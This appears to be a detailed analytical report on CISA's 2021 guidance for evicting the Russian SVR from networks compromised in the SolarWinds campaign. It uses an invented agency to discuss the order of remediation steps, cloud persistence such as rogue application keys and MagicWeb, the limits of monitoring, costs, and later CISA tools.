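For applications, CISA points agencies to its own tool, Sparrow, or to Mandiant's Azure AD Investigator. CISA (2021) had released Sparrow on 24 December 2020, eleven days after its emergency directive. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* (2021) explains what it searched for:

- changes to trusted domains and federation settings
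- new or altered keys on applications
- users, groups or applications that somebody had added to a privileged role
- permissions that users had granted to applications, and applications that could reach mail through Microsoft's programming interface
- logins whose record contained the value 16457, a possible sign of a forged SAML token

CISA described Sparrow, which filtered for the techniques used in this campaign, as "neither comprehensive nor exhaustive". The value 16457 was a weak clue because it could also come from outside partners with guest access, and Microsoft no longer published documentation for it.

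Much of what Sparrow reported came from Microsoft's audit log, which kept records for only 90 days under a standard license in 2021. Under a more expensive license, the log kept them for a year, but only those made from the day the customer bought it. If the SVR had added the archiver's second key in August 2020, a search under the standard license at the end of April 2021 would miss the addition, because the log would reach back only to the end of January.

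The key is still attached to the archiver, so the bureau's investigators find it by listing each application's current keys, which doesn't depend on the log. But CISA saw the SVR briefly create applications and use them to give other applications more permissions. If the SVR then deleted such an application, the list would miss it, and only the log would show that it had existed. An agency needs to search both the log and the current keys, though for events before the log begins it can only search the current keys.

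Investigators also have to check both an application's registration, which serves as its blueprint, and its service principal, which exists in each tenant that uses the application. Mandiant saw the SVR add keys to both. If an outside company makes the archiver, the registration is in that company's tenant. An intruder who adds a key there can read every customer's mail, and the bureau can't see or delete the key. The bureau would have to remove the archiver's permissions in its own tenant and wait for the company to clean up.

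Mandiant's tool lists applications that have both a key and certain high-risk permissions, and administrators then confirm with their colleagues that each key is legitimate. CISA tells agencies to review their applications and repair the compromised ones. Suppose 22 of the bureau's 140 applications meet both conditions (again, invented numbers). With so few, the bureau could replace the keys on all 22 without judging which are genuine. This would also remove any rogue key on them that the review had missed, and the interruptions would be tolerable over a holiday weekend.

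The last part of step 9 is to "perform IdP review and eviction", another check of the identity providers. CISA doesn't explain why the agency should repeat the review it began with. A likely reason is that the SVR could have added a provider while the work was under way.

### How the published orders differ

Microsoft, Mandiant and CISA published their advice within five months of one another, and they disagree about the order of work and how strictly to follow it.

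| | Microsoft, December 2020 | Mandiant, January 2021 | CISA, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strict is the order? | "Very situational" | A suggested plan | Follow it as listed |
| Where does the work begin? | Depends on the investigation | The office network | The office network, offline |
| When does federation end? | During repair of the office network, as the safest option | Not in the plan, which removes only the intruder's providers | After repair of the office network |
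| When do application keys go? | No fixed point | Before the general revocation of tokens | After it |

Mandiant starts with the on-premises network because many of the secrets that give access to the cloud are kept there. It suggests cutting off the SVR's remote access by blocking addresses and removing backdoors. Its plan does not include taking the whole network offline, so more of the organization can keep working, but anything the team misses can still communicate during the cleanup.

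The order in the last row matters. CISA has agencies revoke all tokens before they examine mailboxes, settings and applications. If a compromised application can change the directory, the SVR can use it after the revocation to create a new administrator, log in and obtain new tokens. Mandiant avoids this problem by removing the intruder's providers and application keys before revoking tokens. An agency following CISA's order can easily fix it by revoking all tokens a second time at the end, though everyone will have to log in again.

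### The tenant during steps 1 to 8

In the bureau's schedule, about three and a half days pass between the disconnection on Thursday evening and the start of step 9 on Monday. Throughout that time, the SVR can use the tenant to read mail through the archiver, sign a token as an administrator, add keys to more applications and open more inboxes to the Default user.

Microsoft 365 is still running, and the bureau's staff can reach it from home, but federated logins go through the ADFS server, which is now offline. Staff who are already logged in may be able to continue for a while, but everyone else is locked out. Maria may be unable to open her mailbox for most of the weekend, while the SVR still can because its forged tokens don't need the server.

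Administrators can get locked out in the same way. If all the bureau's cloud administrators log in through ADFS, nobody can begin step 9 once step 1 is complete. CISA doesn't mention this problem and has organizations create cloud-only administrators in step 9. The bureau needs at least one cloud-only administrator account before it disconnects. Many organizations keep "break-glass" accounts for emergencies, and Microsoft recommends resetting their passwords, since the SVR may have the old ones.

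CISA doesn't say why it leaves the cloud until the ninth step. The obvious reason is that a compromised office network would undo the work by copying altered accounts to the tenant or exposing a new signing certificate. This is a good reason while the two are connected, but a much weaker one once the bureau has disconnected its network, because its synchronization server can't reach the tenant. The SVR might still have the password for the synchronization service's cloud account, which works from anywhere, but the bureau can disable that account in a minute.

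A better argument for waiting is that if the bureau ended federation on Thursday and asked Maria to choose a cloud password that evening, she might type it on an infected laptop. Ordinary users should get new passwords only after the bureau has dealt with their computers.

Splitting the work can meet both concerns. The bureau creates and tests two cloud-only administrators a few days early. On Thursday at 18:00, as the engineers disconnect the office, a second team with clean laptops and a separate internet connection ends federation, disables the synchronization account, replaces the 22 applications' keys and revokes all tokens. Staff have no cloud passwords yet, so only the two administrators can log in until Monday, when the bureau carries out step 9 in full, but most staff would have been locked out for the weekend anyway.

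This is closer to Microsoft's safest option than to CISA's order, and the bureau would have to justify it to CISA as a deviation. It needs a second team, which a small agency may not have. It also doesn't remove footholds the team hasn't thought of, such as the inboxes open to Default, although the SVR would need a working account to use those. But it removes the SVR's most powerful known ways into the tenant just as the SVR learns that the eviction has begun.

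### Changes since 2021

Several tools and names in CISA's instructions are out of date. Microsoft has renamed Azure Active Directory as Microsoft Entra ID and made its advanced auditing part of Purview Audit. CISA's *Using Aviary to Analyze Post-Compromise Threat Activity in M365 Environments* (2021) announced a dashboard for displaying Sparrow's results, but CISA archived the project on 27 December 2022 and no longer maintains it. An agency repeating step 9 today would need a different tool.

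The list of known techniques has also grown. The first version of *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* covered four ways into Microsoft 365 and gave an eight-step plan. The later edition covers eight techniques and adds two steps to the plan, for folder permissions and the impersonation role. Burns and colleagues added their warning about impersonation on 28 October 2021, more than three months after CISA's deadline, so an agency could have followed all the published advice in July without ever looking for impersonation.

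Mailbox auditing is on by default in new tenants, according to Mandiant, but organizations with older tenants have to enable it for each mailbox. The Rivers Bureau has an older tenant, and its director's mailbox had no auditing until the investigators turned it on.

Microsoft still advises keeping cloud administrators separate from the on-premises network. Its current guide *Configure Microsoft Entra for increased security* tells organizations to find privileged users synchronized from on-premises, create cloud-only accounts for them and remove the old accounts from their privileged roles. Microsoft's workshop material adds that cloud-only administrators are also protected if federation fails, as it would have on the bureau's first evening offline.

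Microsoft is also still revising *Protecting Microsoft 365 from on-premises attacks*, one of the documents CISA relied on in step 9. *Protect M365 From On Premises Attacks* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records an edit in August 2026. Microsoft's document now links to instructions for creating groups in the cloud and copying them to Active Directory, the opposite direction from the one the SVR exploited.

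## Judging whether the intruder is gone

By Tuesday afternoon the Rivers Bureau has worked through CISA's list, and its director asks whether the SVR is gone. The question combines three claims that need different evidence:

- The bureau has finished every task. The engineers can check this.
- Nobody sees any intruder activity. This depends on what the bureau records and who looks at it.
- No foothold remains. Nobody can observe this directly.

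The bureau could finish every task in July and still leave the SVR with the ApplicationImpersonation role, which the advice published by then did not cover. If the SVR did not use the role until winter, the bureau would see no activity before then. On the other hand, the 47 laptops that missed the eviction may all be clean.

CISA asks agencies to confirm that they have completed their eviction tasks and to keep looking for intruder activity. Agencies also estimate the residual risk, which is the chance that they missed some access, but CISA does not ask them to certify that no foothold remains.

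| Point in the guidance | What the agency does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Step 11 | Checks each task on every system and account | Whether it finished the tasks |
| Report to senior leaders | Lists finished and unfinished work and assesses the risk | How much its own staff think they missed |
| Reconnection | Leaders decide whether they trust the work | Nothing new |
| 60-day program | Restricts administrator accounts further | Nothing directly, but misuse becomes easier to spot |
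| Report to CISA | Submits a checklist and its risk assessment | Nothing new, unless CISA questions it |
| Continued watch | Looks for the SVR on the network and in the cloud | Whether anyone sees the SVR |

Monitoring can show that an intruder's activity continues, but not that it has stopped for good. CISA sometimes words its guidance more strongly than this. It describes the post-eviction phase as actions to "ensure eviction was successful", and it wants the later monitoring to help verify that all of the intruder's activity has stopped.

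### Checking the work

The first of the five questions in Step 11 is whether the agency has completed every task on all the systems and accounts the task applies to. CISA "highly recommends" a process for confirming this, but doesn't require the people who confirm the work to be different from those who did it.

The bureau can check for itself whether some tasks were completed. Active Directory records when each account last changed its password, so the engineers search for accounts whose passwords are older than Sunday's reset. They find eleven, all used by a payroll program whose manager had asked for a delay.

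CISA also asks whether machines that still need work are off the network. A missing laptop with a disabled directory account could still send traffic to other machines if someone plugged it into an office network port, so the engineers block all 47 machines at the network switches too.

The next question is whether the machines have current security patches, especially those that needed reimaging. If the bureau's standard copy of Windows is a year old, a reimaged computer may be easier to break into than it was before. The engineers need to have downloaded the patches before they disconnected from the internet.

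The last two questions are whether, after the eviction, the agency's central log-analysis system receives records from the cloud and whether somebody monitors privileged cloud accounts and service principals. An agency could answer no to both and still have removed the SVR completely, but if it hadn't, it would have little chance of noticing.

### The decision to reconnect

The agency's leaders then receive a list of finished and unfinished tasks and an assessment of the remaining risk. CISA gives no scale for that risk and does not say how much of it should keep an agency offline. Leaders decide whether to reconnect based on their confidence "in the actions taken", which does not prove that the SVR has left.

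The Rivers Bureau's report lists the 47 laptops, the mailbox subfolders that nobody has opened, and the months for which the tenant's audit logs had expired. It gives a 26% chance that a foothold remains, which is the figure from the earlier illustration for a four-week search and full password resets. A real agency would largely have to guess this figure.

The 26% alarms the director, who asks whether to stay offline for another week. Using the week to rebuild several hundred more computers would reduce the risk, but leaving the network idle would not. Checking the subfolders would also reduce it, but they are in Microsoft 365, so the bureau can check them after it reconnects. Because the director has no more technicians to offer, the bureau reconnects on Tuesday evening.

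### Sixty days of new rules for administrators

After reconnecting, an agency has 60 days to tighten control of its administrator accounts. CISA warns that this takes a lot of work and will probably disrupt operations, so it wants a plan for testing what breaks. The main changes are:

- The remaining administrators get dedicated workstations.
- Administrators may control machines through Remote Desktop only if they are on a short list, and normally only from those workstations.
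- Rights over the whole domain expire after a set time, and an administrator needs a second login check to obtain them.
- Administrators who maintain domain controllers can run only the commands they need.
- Windows' Credential Guard protects stored credentials, although some older hardware can't run it.

These rules make a foothold the agency missed less useful to the SVR. If the SVR still has an administrator's password, it now also needs an approved workstation and a second login check. The rules don't apply to application keys.

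Limiting administrators to certain workstations also makes monitoring easier. A login to a domain controller from the print server could be somebody fixing a problem if administrators may work from any computer, but it needs an explanation if they may use only twelve workstations.

### Why a quiet network proves little

When an intruder uses stolen accounts and Windows' own tools, the records show a known user running a known program. CISA recommends combining behavioral analytics, software that learns what each account usually does, with counts of how often each kind of event occurs. It says this is often the only way defenders can notice anything unusual.

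The method needs a record of normal behavior that includes none of the intruder's activity. If the bureau had never found the archiver's second key and had started measuring on the day it reconnected, the software would have recorded two sets of nightly logins by the archiver, the real ones and the SVR's, and treated both as normal.

A large organization also has many rare but harmless events. If the bureau records 20,000 logins a day and the software flags one in a thousand, analysts have 1,200 alerts to examine over 60 days, and perhaps three of those come from the SVR. The address a login comes from is a less useful clue than it used to be. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint cyber security advisory warns Russian state actors are adapting their tactics* lists residential proxies among the SVR's methods. These send traffic through ordinary home internet connections, so the SVR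 can look like an employee working from home.

Even perfect monitoring cannot detect the SVR while it is inactive. CISA asks for extended vigilance because the SVR has shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity". GoldMax, for example, could stay inactive until a set date months away.

How much a quiet period should reassure the bureau can be worked out. Let $p$ be the chance that a foothold remains when the bureau reconnects, and $d$ the chance that its analysts would notice the SVR during the watch if one did. After a watch in which they notice nothing, the chance that a foothold remains is

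$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

The value of $d$ is the chance that the SVR uses its foothold during the watch, multiplied by the chance that the analysts recognize it. With $p$ at 26% and invented values for the rest, 60 quiet days give:

| Intruder | Uses the foothold within 60 days | Analysts recognize it | Chance that a foothold remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, with obvious malware | 95% | 90% | 5% |
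| Active, with ordinary accounts | 95% | 30% | 20% |
| Patient, with ordinary accounts | 20% | 30% | 25% |

If the intruder is patient, two months without signs of activity lower the estimated risk that it is still inside by only about one percentage point. A full year without signs, treated as six independent two-month periods, would lower the risk only to about 20%. The victims of the original campaign also noticed nothing for most of 2020 while the SVR was in their networks.

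CISA's list of common questions includes whether it will supply new techniques to look for if an agency is reinfected. The answer refers agencies to the table they had already used in pre-eviction, so both the search in May and the monitoring in August could miss a technique that isn't in that table. CISA advises even Category 2 organizations, where the SVR had apparently never used its backdoor, to continue enhanced monitoring.

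### What agencies reported

The public evidence on results is mostly about tasks. In its January 2022 review, GAO counted what 23 civilian agencies had told CISA under ED 21-01:

| Question | Yes | No | Not applicable or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the agency seen anomalous activity? | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Had it done forensic analysis? | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Did it have enough data to tell what had happened in the past 180 days? | 11 | 6 | 6 |

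Fourteen agencies saw nothing unusual, but six agencies could not tell what had happened on their networks. GAO doesn't show how many agencies were in both groups, so it's unclear how many of the fourteen could have detected unusual activity. Even for the eleven agencies with enough data, 180 days of data may not have covered the first months of the intrusion.

Eight of the twelve agencies that gave GAO their lessons from the SolarWinds and Exchange incidents said that gaps in network and log coverage had slowed their response. Some had kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others had kept none.

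By August 2021, a month after the deadline, four agencies had finished or planned the eviction steps, and CISA was still reviewing the responses. GAO doesn't distinguish the agencies that had finished from those that only had a plan, or describe their deviations. In its summary, GAO treats the response to the March 2021 Microsoft Exchange attacks as complete and the SolarWinds response as continuing. It also warned that the SVR might have undiscovered access.

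No public figure appears to exist for how many agencies disconnected their networks or how many found the SVR again afterwards, and GAO reports neither. The National Security Council reviewed the government's response but restricted the review's contents. A presidential order of May 2021 called for a Cyber Safety Review Board, with SolarWinds as its first subject, but the board did not yet exist by December.

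Officials from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told GAO that their agencies would also keep searching for activity linked to the SVR's campaign. Their searches may not depend on a victim's own logs, so they could be valuable where those logs are poor. But the public can't conclude much if these agencies report nothing, because they could keep a discovery secret.

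CISA came closest to officially declaring the work complete in January 2026, when it closed ED 21-01. In the announcement, which HSToday reprinted, CISA covered ten directives at once and said that agencies had carried out the required actions or that a later directive now covered them. Completing those actions does not establish that the SVR is gone, and the original directive did not require its absence. The directive was to last until every agency had installed a corrected version of Orion, or until CISA ended it in some other way.

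### A backdoor that could survive a cleanup

Later SVR operations could provide evidence of whether evictions worked, but only if someone knows that the victim had completed an eviction and how the SVR got back in. The backdoor described in Microsoft's *MagicWeb* (2022) shows how hard it is to meet both conditions.

MagicWeb runs inside ADFS, the server that issues login tokens. The SVR, which already had administrator control of a customer's ADFS server, changed a settings file so that ADFS loaded an altered copy of one of its components at startup. The altered component inspected the certificates users presented when logging in. If a certificate contained a particular number, MagicWeb skipped the normal checks, including multifactor authentication, and let the holder log in as anyone.

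If the Rivers Bureau had kept federation and MagicWeb had been on its ADFS server during the eviction, replacing the token-signing certificate twice would not have helped, because the bureau's own server would have signed the SVR's tokens with the new key. New passwords would not have helped either. CISA's search for cloud logins without a matching on-premises record would probably have found nothing, since the server itself would have issued these tokens. Rebuilding the server would have removed MagicWeb, but under CISA's test the bureau might not have rebuilt a server that showed no sign of alteration.

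MagicWeb is also difficult to find. Microsoft notes that many organizations exclude ADFS folders from virus scans because the scans slow the server down. The genuine component can look unsigned in ordinary tools, so a missing signature isn't conclusive. Microsoft also expects the SVR to use different numbers for each victim, which makes published fingerprints nearly useless. In the known case, eight Microsoft responders and the customer's security team found MagicWeb by following irregularities in certificates.

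Microsoft believes the SVR probably installed MagicWeb during an ongoing compromise, possibly to keep its access through the cleanup. Microsoft does not say that the customer had tried to evict the SVR before, so the case does not show a failed eviction or a new intrusion after a successful one. Nor does Microsoft say that the customer had ever run Orion. MagicWeb is more direct evidence than anything known from 2020 that the SVR prepares for eviction, but Microsoft describes that motive only as possible.

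### Coming back through abandoned accounts

The clearest public evidence of failed evictions is two sentences in *SVR Cyber Actors Adapt Tactics for Initial Cloud Access*, a February 2024 advisory by CISA and partners including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. After responders evicted the SVR and forced all users to reset their passwords, it regained access by logging in to inactive accounts and following the instructions to choose new passwords.

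Administrators can reset passwords by assigning every account a new random one or by requiring each user to choose one at the next login. With the second method, the old password may still work once. Suppose a hydrologist who retired from an agency in 2019 still has an account there, and the SVR stole its password in 2020. Current employees will replace their passwords when they next log in, but the hydrologist never will, so the SVR can log in with the old password and choose a new one.

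If the SVR itself changed the hydrologist's password, the bureau's check for old passwords would show the account as properly reset.

These cases are failed evictions if the SVR had the passwords before the eviction, but new intrusions if it guessed them afterwards. The advisory doesn't explain how the SVR got the passwords, or say whether any of the victims had followed CISA's 2021 guidance, under which agencies delete unnecessary accounts before they reset passwords. An agency that did this thoroughly would have had no such accounts left.

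### Secrets stolen from Microsoft's mail

Two months later, CISA ordered agencies to deal with an intrusion outside their own networks. The SVR, which Microsoft by then called Midnight Blizzard, had broken into Microsoft's corporate email accounts and copied emails between Microsoft and federal agencies. CISA sent Emergency Directive 24-02 to agencies on 2 April 2024 and made it public on 11 April (CISA, 2024).

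Some of the stolen messages contained passwords or other login details that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. According to CISA's *ED 24-02*, the SVR was using these to get into, or try to get into, customers' systems. Microsoft also reported that some parts of the campaign, such as guessing common passwords across many accounts, grew as much as tenfold between January and February.

Agencies that learned of an exposed credential had to act immediately. By 30 April they had to reset credentials in the affected applications, shut down applications they no longer used, and search their login records for misuse. Every affected agency also had to work out what its stolen correspondence contained. This search was more manageable than the one in 2021 because Microsoft could identify the stolen messages and had agreed to provide details of those that contained credentials.

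For the agencies, this was a new intrusion at a supplier, not evidence that their 2021 evictions had failed. CISA doesn't explain in the directive how the SVR got into Microsoft's mail, so readers can't tell from it whether Microsoft had missed an older foothold in its own network. CISA also doesn't say whether the SVR entered any agency's systems.

The theft does limit how long a successful eviction can be relied on to keep the SVR out. Suppose the Rivers Bureau removed every foothold in July 2021, and in 2023 one of its engineers emailed the archiver's new key to Microsoft's support staff. In 2024 the SVR could log in as the archiver again, and the bureau might well conclude that it had missed the second key three years earlier. The engineers could find out by checking which of the archiver's keys still exist and when each was created.

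## Cost, and who could carry it out

CISA had never put a figure on the cost of evicting the SVR. In March 2021 it told executives that full eviction would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex", and in May it described the steps as resource-intensive. If the Rivers Bureau had to evict the SVR again in 2024, it would know what the first eviction had cost.

Much of the cost never appears on an invoice. These estimates for the bureau use invented prices:

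| Kind of cost | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Days offline | 3,000 employees lose half their work on Friday and Tuesday, at $500 a day each | $1.5 million |
| Outside responders | Ten people for ten weeks, at $12,000 a week each | $1.2 million |
| Overtime | 60 of the bureau's own staff for five days, at $600 a day each | $0.2 million |
| Replaced equipment | 400 computers too old for Credential Guard, at $1,200 each | $0.5 million |
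| New administrator rules | 50 administrators lose an hour a day for 60 days, at $75 an hour | $0.2 million |

The total is about $3.6 million, and the holiday weekend helps keep it that low. Five working days offline would raise the cost of lost work from $1.5 million to $3.75 million, an increase of $2.25 million, which is nearly twice what the bureau pays its outside responders.

These estimates leave out harm to the public. If the bureau issues flood warnings, failing to warn a town could do more harm than everything listed in the table. CISA recommends a thorough risk assessment before the eviction phase so that leaders know which critical functions the work could interrupt.

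Some disruption also lasts much longer than five days. The Treasury Department reported its SolarWinds intrusion to CISA on 12 December 2020. When it wrote its budget request for fiscal 2022, all its SolarWinds products were still offline.

The table also omits later modernization, such as better logging and monitoring, which can cost more than the eviction. Most of the public budget figures are for this kind of work.

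### The $750 million request

On 28 May 2021, two weeks after CISA published the guidance, the Biden administration asked Congress for $750 million to respond to the SolarWinds intrusions. The money was meant for nine agencies that the incident had "significantly impacted", according to *Cybersecurity Enhancement Account*, the U.S. Treasury's explanation of its own request. Treasury's share was $114.027 million, about 15% of the total.

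CyberScoop's *Biden budget seeks $750 million to respond to SolarWinds compromises* noted that the proposal needed congressional approval and that the budget documents gave few specifics about what the money would fix. Nextgov's *Biden Budget Ups Request for Civilian Agencies' Cybersecurity* reported that the Energy Department's chief information officer would need more resources after SolarWinds. It also reported a request for over $100 million more for cybersecurity at the State Department, but did not link that increase to the $750 million.

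Treasury's request is detailed enough to show what it wanted to buy. It combined the $114 million with $18 million for other security work, for a total of $132 million:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Threat hunting, log collection and certificate security | $67.7 million |
| A monitoring center for services that Treasury's bureaus share | $26.1 million |
| New security architecture, monitoring and scanning tools | $10.8 million |
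| Cloud security | $7.5 million |
| Rebuilding a clean environment | $5.1 million |
| Forensic investigation and advice | $2.5 million |
| Everything else | $12.2 million |

Only the rebuilding and the forensic work closely resemble CISA's eviction steps, and together they make up about 6% of the request. Even these may include work outside CISA's guidance. Most of the rest would help Treasury detect or prevent future intrusions.

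Treasury wanted part of a $2 million infrastructure line to protect "the conversion of Active Directory Trusts to Federation". This seems to conflict with CISA's advice to avoid federation whenever possible. Treasury may have meant federation among its own bureaus, which would not necessarily expose its cloud tenant in the same way.

The $750 million request does not show what an eviction costs. Fiscal 2022 began on 1 October 2021, eleven weeks after CISA's deadline, so an agency that finished on time had to pay for the work with other money. The request covers tools that agencies would use for years, but not the work their employees couldn't do while the network was offline. According to Treasury, the request does not focus on "wholesale replacement of IT systems", so it would not pay for the full rebuild that CISA considered the safest action in many cases.

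Congress had already provided some money before the deadline. In *Testimony of the Federal Chief Information Security Officer*, DeRusha (2021) told senators that the American Rescue Plan included $650 million for CISA to monitor federal networks and respond to incidents, and $1 billion for a fund to modernize government technology. DeRusha called the cybersecurity money "just a down payment" after decades of underinvestment. Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, wrote that CISA was using its share to hire staff and give agencies commercial security tools. These sums were for the whole civilian government, so they don't show the cost of an eviction either.

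### A guess of $100 billion

In January 2021, CQ-Roll Call's *Cleaning up SolarWinds hack may cost as much as $100 billion* (2021) gave a far larger figure in its headline but no calculation for it. The only method the article described came from Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker who founded the security company Rendition Infosec. He multiplied the cost of responding to each breach by 18,000 victims and said the total could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

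A total of $100 billion is about $5.6 million for each of the 18,000 customers. But SolarWinds estimated that the SVR had compromised fewer than 100 of them, and 100 full responses at the same price would cost about $560 million.

The other 17,900 customers still had to check whether the SVR had used the backdoor. If each check cost $50,000 (an invented figure), the checks would add about $900 million and bring the total to roughly $1.5 billion. Neither total is a reliable estimate, but the comparison shows how much of the $100 billion depends on treating every customer as the victim of a full intrusion. CQ-Roll Call also reported a government statement that the SVR had gone further into far fewer networks.

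### What an organization needs before it starts

CISA lists the tasks but leaves the methods to each organization. Anyone who wants to carry them out within a few months needs to have most of the following already:

- an inventory of computers, accounts and applications, because nobody can reset an account they don't know exists
- a list of every connection to the outside world
- logs that go back to the start of the intrusion, and a system for searching them
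- engineers who understand how data moves across the network's trust boundaries
- enough administrators to run the eviction while others keep essential services working
- clean copies of the software that the organization will reinstall

An organization can fill some of these gaps quickly by hiring engineers and buying new computers, but it can't recover last summer's logs if nobody kept them. Money helps only partly with an inventory, because outside specialists who build one still have to ask the organization's own staff what each system does.

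Goldstein accepts in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that some organizations may find eviction time-consuming or need outside support. He still urges everyone potentially affected to invest the necessary resources.

### Large agencies

CISA had in mind organizations like a large civilian agency, which has IT staff, CISA's support and offices that can close for a long weekend. The four agencies that had finished or planned the eviction steps by August 2021 evidently thought the work was possible, although all four deviated from the instructions.

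Larger organizations also find it harder to know what is on their networks. The U.S. Treasury explains in its budget request that one team monitored the department's outer perimeter while each bureau monitored its own systems. No one was assigned to monitor the services the bureaus shared, including personnel records and login credentials.

On 29 August 2019, one of these shared systems became reachable from the internet by mistake, and no alarm went off. The team at the perimeter saw only valid internal addresses and didn't know the system well enough to recognize the traffic as wrong. Treasury fixed the problem, but the case shows that CISA's first eviction step is difficult because a department can't sever a connection it doesn't know about.

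Large agencies also have trouble finding staff. DeRusha testified that federal agencies struggled to match private-sector pay and to replace departing employees quickly enough. Outside companies could supply specialists, but CISA had given every affected agency the same deadline, and private victims needed the same specialists. Even an agency with enough money might have had to wait for an experienced team.

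### Hospitals, utilities and industrial equipment

A hospital or water utility can't close for several days, but CISA (2021) included both in its invitation to use the document. The American Hospital Association posted a copy within a week of the guidance's release.

The strongest published criticism came two months earlier, in response to CISA's March advice to executives. Industrial Cyber's *New CISA documentation on SolarWinds for critical infrastructure entities* argues that disconnecting for several days is "close to impossible" for government agencies and critical infrastructure. The article cites operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Much of it is old and expensive, it is designed to run continuously, and a failure could be catastrophic.

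An ordinary government office may still be able to disconnect despite these reasons, which apply less directly to disconnecting than to some of the later steps. A pump controller that doesn't use the internet can keep running when the utility cuts its outside connection, but reimaging the computer that controls the pump, or restarting every server at once, could stop the pump.

The guidance also excludes industrial control systems that share no trust relationship or credentials with Orion, because they count as a separate network. A utility with such control systems could disconnect and rebuild its office systems while its pumps keep running, provided the pumps don't depend on the office systems for something else, such as their operating schedules.

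CISA's May guidance contains three partial answers for equipment on the same network. The first is an exception that lets an organization keep clean machines online if it can identify and isolate all the compromised ones. A utility with good records might qualify, but one whose old controllers keep no logs would struggle to prove they are clean.

CISA also recommends a risk assessment and outside help. A utility's leaders can use the assessment to learn which pumps would stop, but it can't keep them running. Industrial Cyber quotes the consultancy PwC's warning against responders who apply ordinary office methods to industrial systems by trial and error. A utility therefore needs specialists in its own kind of equipment, and a team that has evicted intruders from government offices may not be qualified.

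How well a hospital copes with five days offline depends largely on where it keeps its data. If it stores patient records on its own servers, nurses can still read them, and an outside laboratory can telephone urgent results. If a cloud company stores the records, doctors lose access as soon as the hospital disconnects, unless the hospital has prepared a local copy. Even a hospital with its own record servers would have to rebuild them in stages, keeping a working copy available at all times.

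*CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) describes a program CISA began in May 2026 to prepare operators for working in isolation. The program asks operators to plan to disconnect their industrial systems from outside suppliers, telecommunications networks and their own business systems while continuing to provide essential services. It also asks them to document their systems, keep backups and practice restoring compromised equipment while isolated.

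CI Fortify addresses disruptive attacks during a crisis, but a utility that had rehearsed a plan for them could use much of it in an eviction. It would already know which outside connections its pumps need and which customers it must supply first. Industrial Cyber's objection still applies to operators that haven't prepared, and CISA's request does not show how many have.

### Small firms

A small firm has fewer systems to disconnect but may have nobody who can investigate them. An engineering company might have 40 computers, one part-time IT contractor and a copy of Orion that downloaded a malicious update. A contractor without forensic skills couldn't tell whether the backdoor only sent its first beacons or the SVR went on to use it, so the company would have to pay someone to find out or assume that the SVR did.

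Assuming the worst and reinstalling every computer can take a small firm less time than a large one. If the contractor can reinstall one computer an hour, all 40 would take 40 working hours, and the firm would not first have to decide which ones the SVR had accessed. The Rivers Bureau would need almost two weeks of continuous work to do the same.

The firm would have to clean its Microsoft 365 tenant as well as reinstall its computers, because the tenant could contain an added application key or an altered mailbox setting. A general IT contractor may never have looked for either. A few days of specialist help would probably benefit a small firm most at this step.

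Williams told CQ-Roll Call that large companies with enough resources were rebuilding their systems as a precaution, but not every company could afford to. A firm that can't afford a rebuild can still remove Orion, replace its passwords and application keys, and end cloud sessions. These measures would block some of the SVR's known ways back in, but they fall well short of the full guidance.

### A tool for writing eviction plans

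In July 2025 CISA released a free tool meant to make planning easier. Jermaine Roebuck, who worked on threat hunting at CISA, said the agency had seen organizations struggle over the years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. CISA hired MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, to develop the tool.

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* has two parts. COUN7ER is a database of more than 100 countermeasures, each a single action such as resetting a password or disabling a service. Playbook-NG is a web application that selects countermeasures from the database and assembles them into a plan, which CISA calls a playbook.

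The selection relies on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that gives each known intruder technique an identification number. T1003, for example, covers the theft of passwords and other login credentials from an operating system. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide* describes how a defender makes a plan:

1. The defender starts with an empty plan, a ready-made template or a plan saved earlier. Templates cover threats such as ransomware and particular intruders such as Volt Typhoon.
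2. The defender adds the techniques that investigators have found, either by searching the catalog or by pasting in a report.
3. The application adds the countermeasures for each technique, along with a few baseline measures that are useful in many incidents.
4. The defender reviews the list and removes anything that doesn't apply.
5. The defender exports the plan, for instance as a Word or Excel file.

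Each countermeasure comes with its intended outcome, the preparation it needs, its risks, instructions for carrying it out, and related countermeasures that could be used instead. These entries supply much of the how-to detail that CISA left out in 2021.

The application doesn't keep what defenders enter, so CISA's website holds no record of their investigations. A defender who wants to continue later has to save a file and load it again. On loading the file, the application replaces outdated countermeasures and adds new ones. The Rivers Bureau would need to keep the saved file on the six responders' new laptops.

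The tool's text feature only extracts ATT&CK identification numbers, according to the user guide, so it helps a beginner less than CISA's announcement suggests. CISA advertises plans built from "free text" that describes an intruder's activities, but pasting in "someone added a second key to the archiver" adds nothing to the plan. The investigator has to know the technique's number or search the catalog for it.

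The tool also can't make up for a poor search. It proposes countermeasures for techniques that investigators have identified, so the plan will remove an undiscovered foothold only if a baseline measure or a countermeasure for another technique happens to do so. Roebuck named sequence as one of the main difficulties, but the review page groups the plan by countermeasure or by technique, not by order of work. Defenders who need an order still have to work out which steps depend on others.

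CISA intends the tool for security professionals who know ATT&CK, and warns that using the countermeasures may require expert knowledge and could cause systems to fail. The tool covers techniques used against ordinary business networks, and CISA may add techniques for industrial control systems if suitable countermeasures become available. The tool therefore helps a large agency's security team considerably, a small firm mainly through its contractor, and the team responsible for a utility's pumps much less.

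### Help for the most critical systems

On 26 October 2026 CISA released a new strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, that makes removing intruders a central aim. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) quotes acting director Nick Andersen promising an approach that "actively eliminates adversarial footholds in defense-critical infrastructure" before an adversary can use them as weapons. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes him acknowledging that a strong defense can't guarantee an end to intrusions. He wants organizations to evict intruders "decisively" while keeping critical operations running, which is the same difficulty a hospital faces under the 2021 guidance.

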